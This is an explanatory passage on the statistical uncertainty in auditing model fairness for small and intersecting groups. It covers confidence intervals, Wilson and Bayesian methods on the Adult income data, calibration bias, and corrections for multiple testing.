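Even a perfectly representative test set gives uncertain results for a group with few members in it. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. If the test set has 40 positives from group B and the measured true positive rate is 0.8, the interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, either way, from 0.68 to 0.92. If group A's rate is 0.9 and known almost exactly, these data cannot establish that the model serves B worse, because 0.9 lies within B's interval. An interval of 5 points either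 way at a rate of 0.75 takes about 290 positives, which means about 2,900 people from B with known labels if the base rate is 10%.

The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable when a measured rate is close to 0 or 1. If a model finds all 10 positives in a sample, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the true rate were certainly 100%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing model performance, uses the Wilson interval for such rates. In this example, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

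Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, show the problem on the Adult income data. For each group in the test set, they took the share that a model labelled as high earners and subtracted the share for everyone else. They compared intervals for this difference from the usual formula with those from a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about which values are plausible and updates it with the counts. The intervals below are in percentage points.

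| Group | People in the test set | Usual formula | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |

The usual formula gives the narrowest interval for the group with only two people. If the model labels both of them low earners, there is no variation between them, so the formula gives no uncertainty in the group's rate. Bootstrapping, a common alternative that draws repeated samples from the same two records, gives the same false precision. The Bayesian interval reflects the uncertainty better but depends heavily on its starting assumption. When Ferrara and colleagues based that assumption on the training data, the upper end of the interval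 for the two girls fell from 48.8 to between 0 and 3.7.

Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect a disadvantage, however the model labels them. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model labels 90% of the population negative, a group needs at least 35 people, all labelled negative, to show a statistically significant disadvantage. With no disparity, all the members of a group of 34 would be labelled negative almost 3% of the time. A finding of "no significant violation" in a smaller group is therefore no evidence either way about whether the model treats that group fairly.

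Some measures are also biased against small groups. Calibration error averages the absolute differences between scores and the observed shares of positives, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel. If ten people each have a correct score of 0.5, the share who turn out positive will differ from 0.5 by about 12 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people, the average difference is about 1 point. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) warns that standard calibration measures therefore make a score look worse in a small group than in a large one, even when it is equally well calibrated in both. It recommends reporting an interval for every measure in each group, instead of only a difference or ratio between groups.

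### Intersecting groups

An audit of Black women over 65 can find harms that separate audits by race, sex and age would miss, but each added attribute leaves fewer people in each group. In the running example, the data hold 500 positives from B. If the developer keeps a fifth of them for testing, a true positive rate of 0.8 measured on those 100 positives has an interval of about 8 points either way. Dividing them equally by sex and four age bands leaves 12 or 13 in each group, and the interval widens to about 22 points either way.

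*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If a measured gap is 15 points and its interval runs from 3 to 27, the gap counts as 3. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero. Using this rule in training makes a model less likely to lose accuracy by removing gaps that may be noise. But the same true gap will usually count for less in a smaller group, because its interval is wider. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects to measures that lower the standard of fairness for small groups in this way, but agrees that estimates that ignore uncertainty become meaningless as groups shrink.

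Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups. If a model treats all of them equally and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, about two will appear to have a significant disparity. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each confidence interval about 65% wider. Estimating a rate of 0.75 to within 5 percentage points then requires about 780 positives in each group instead of 290, or more than 31,000 across all 40.
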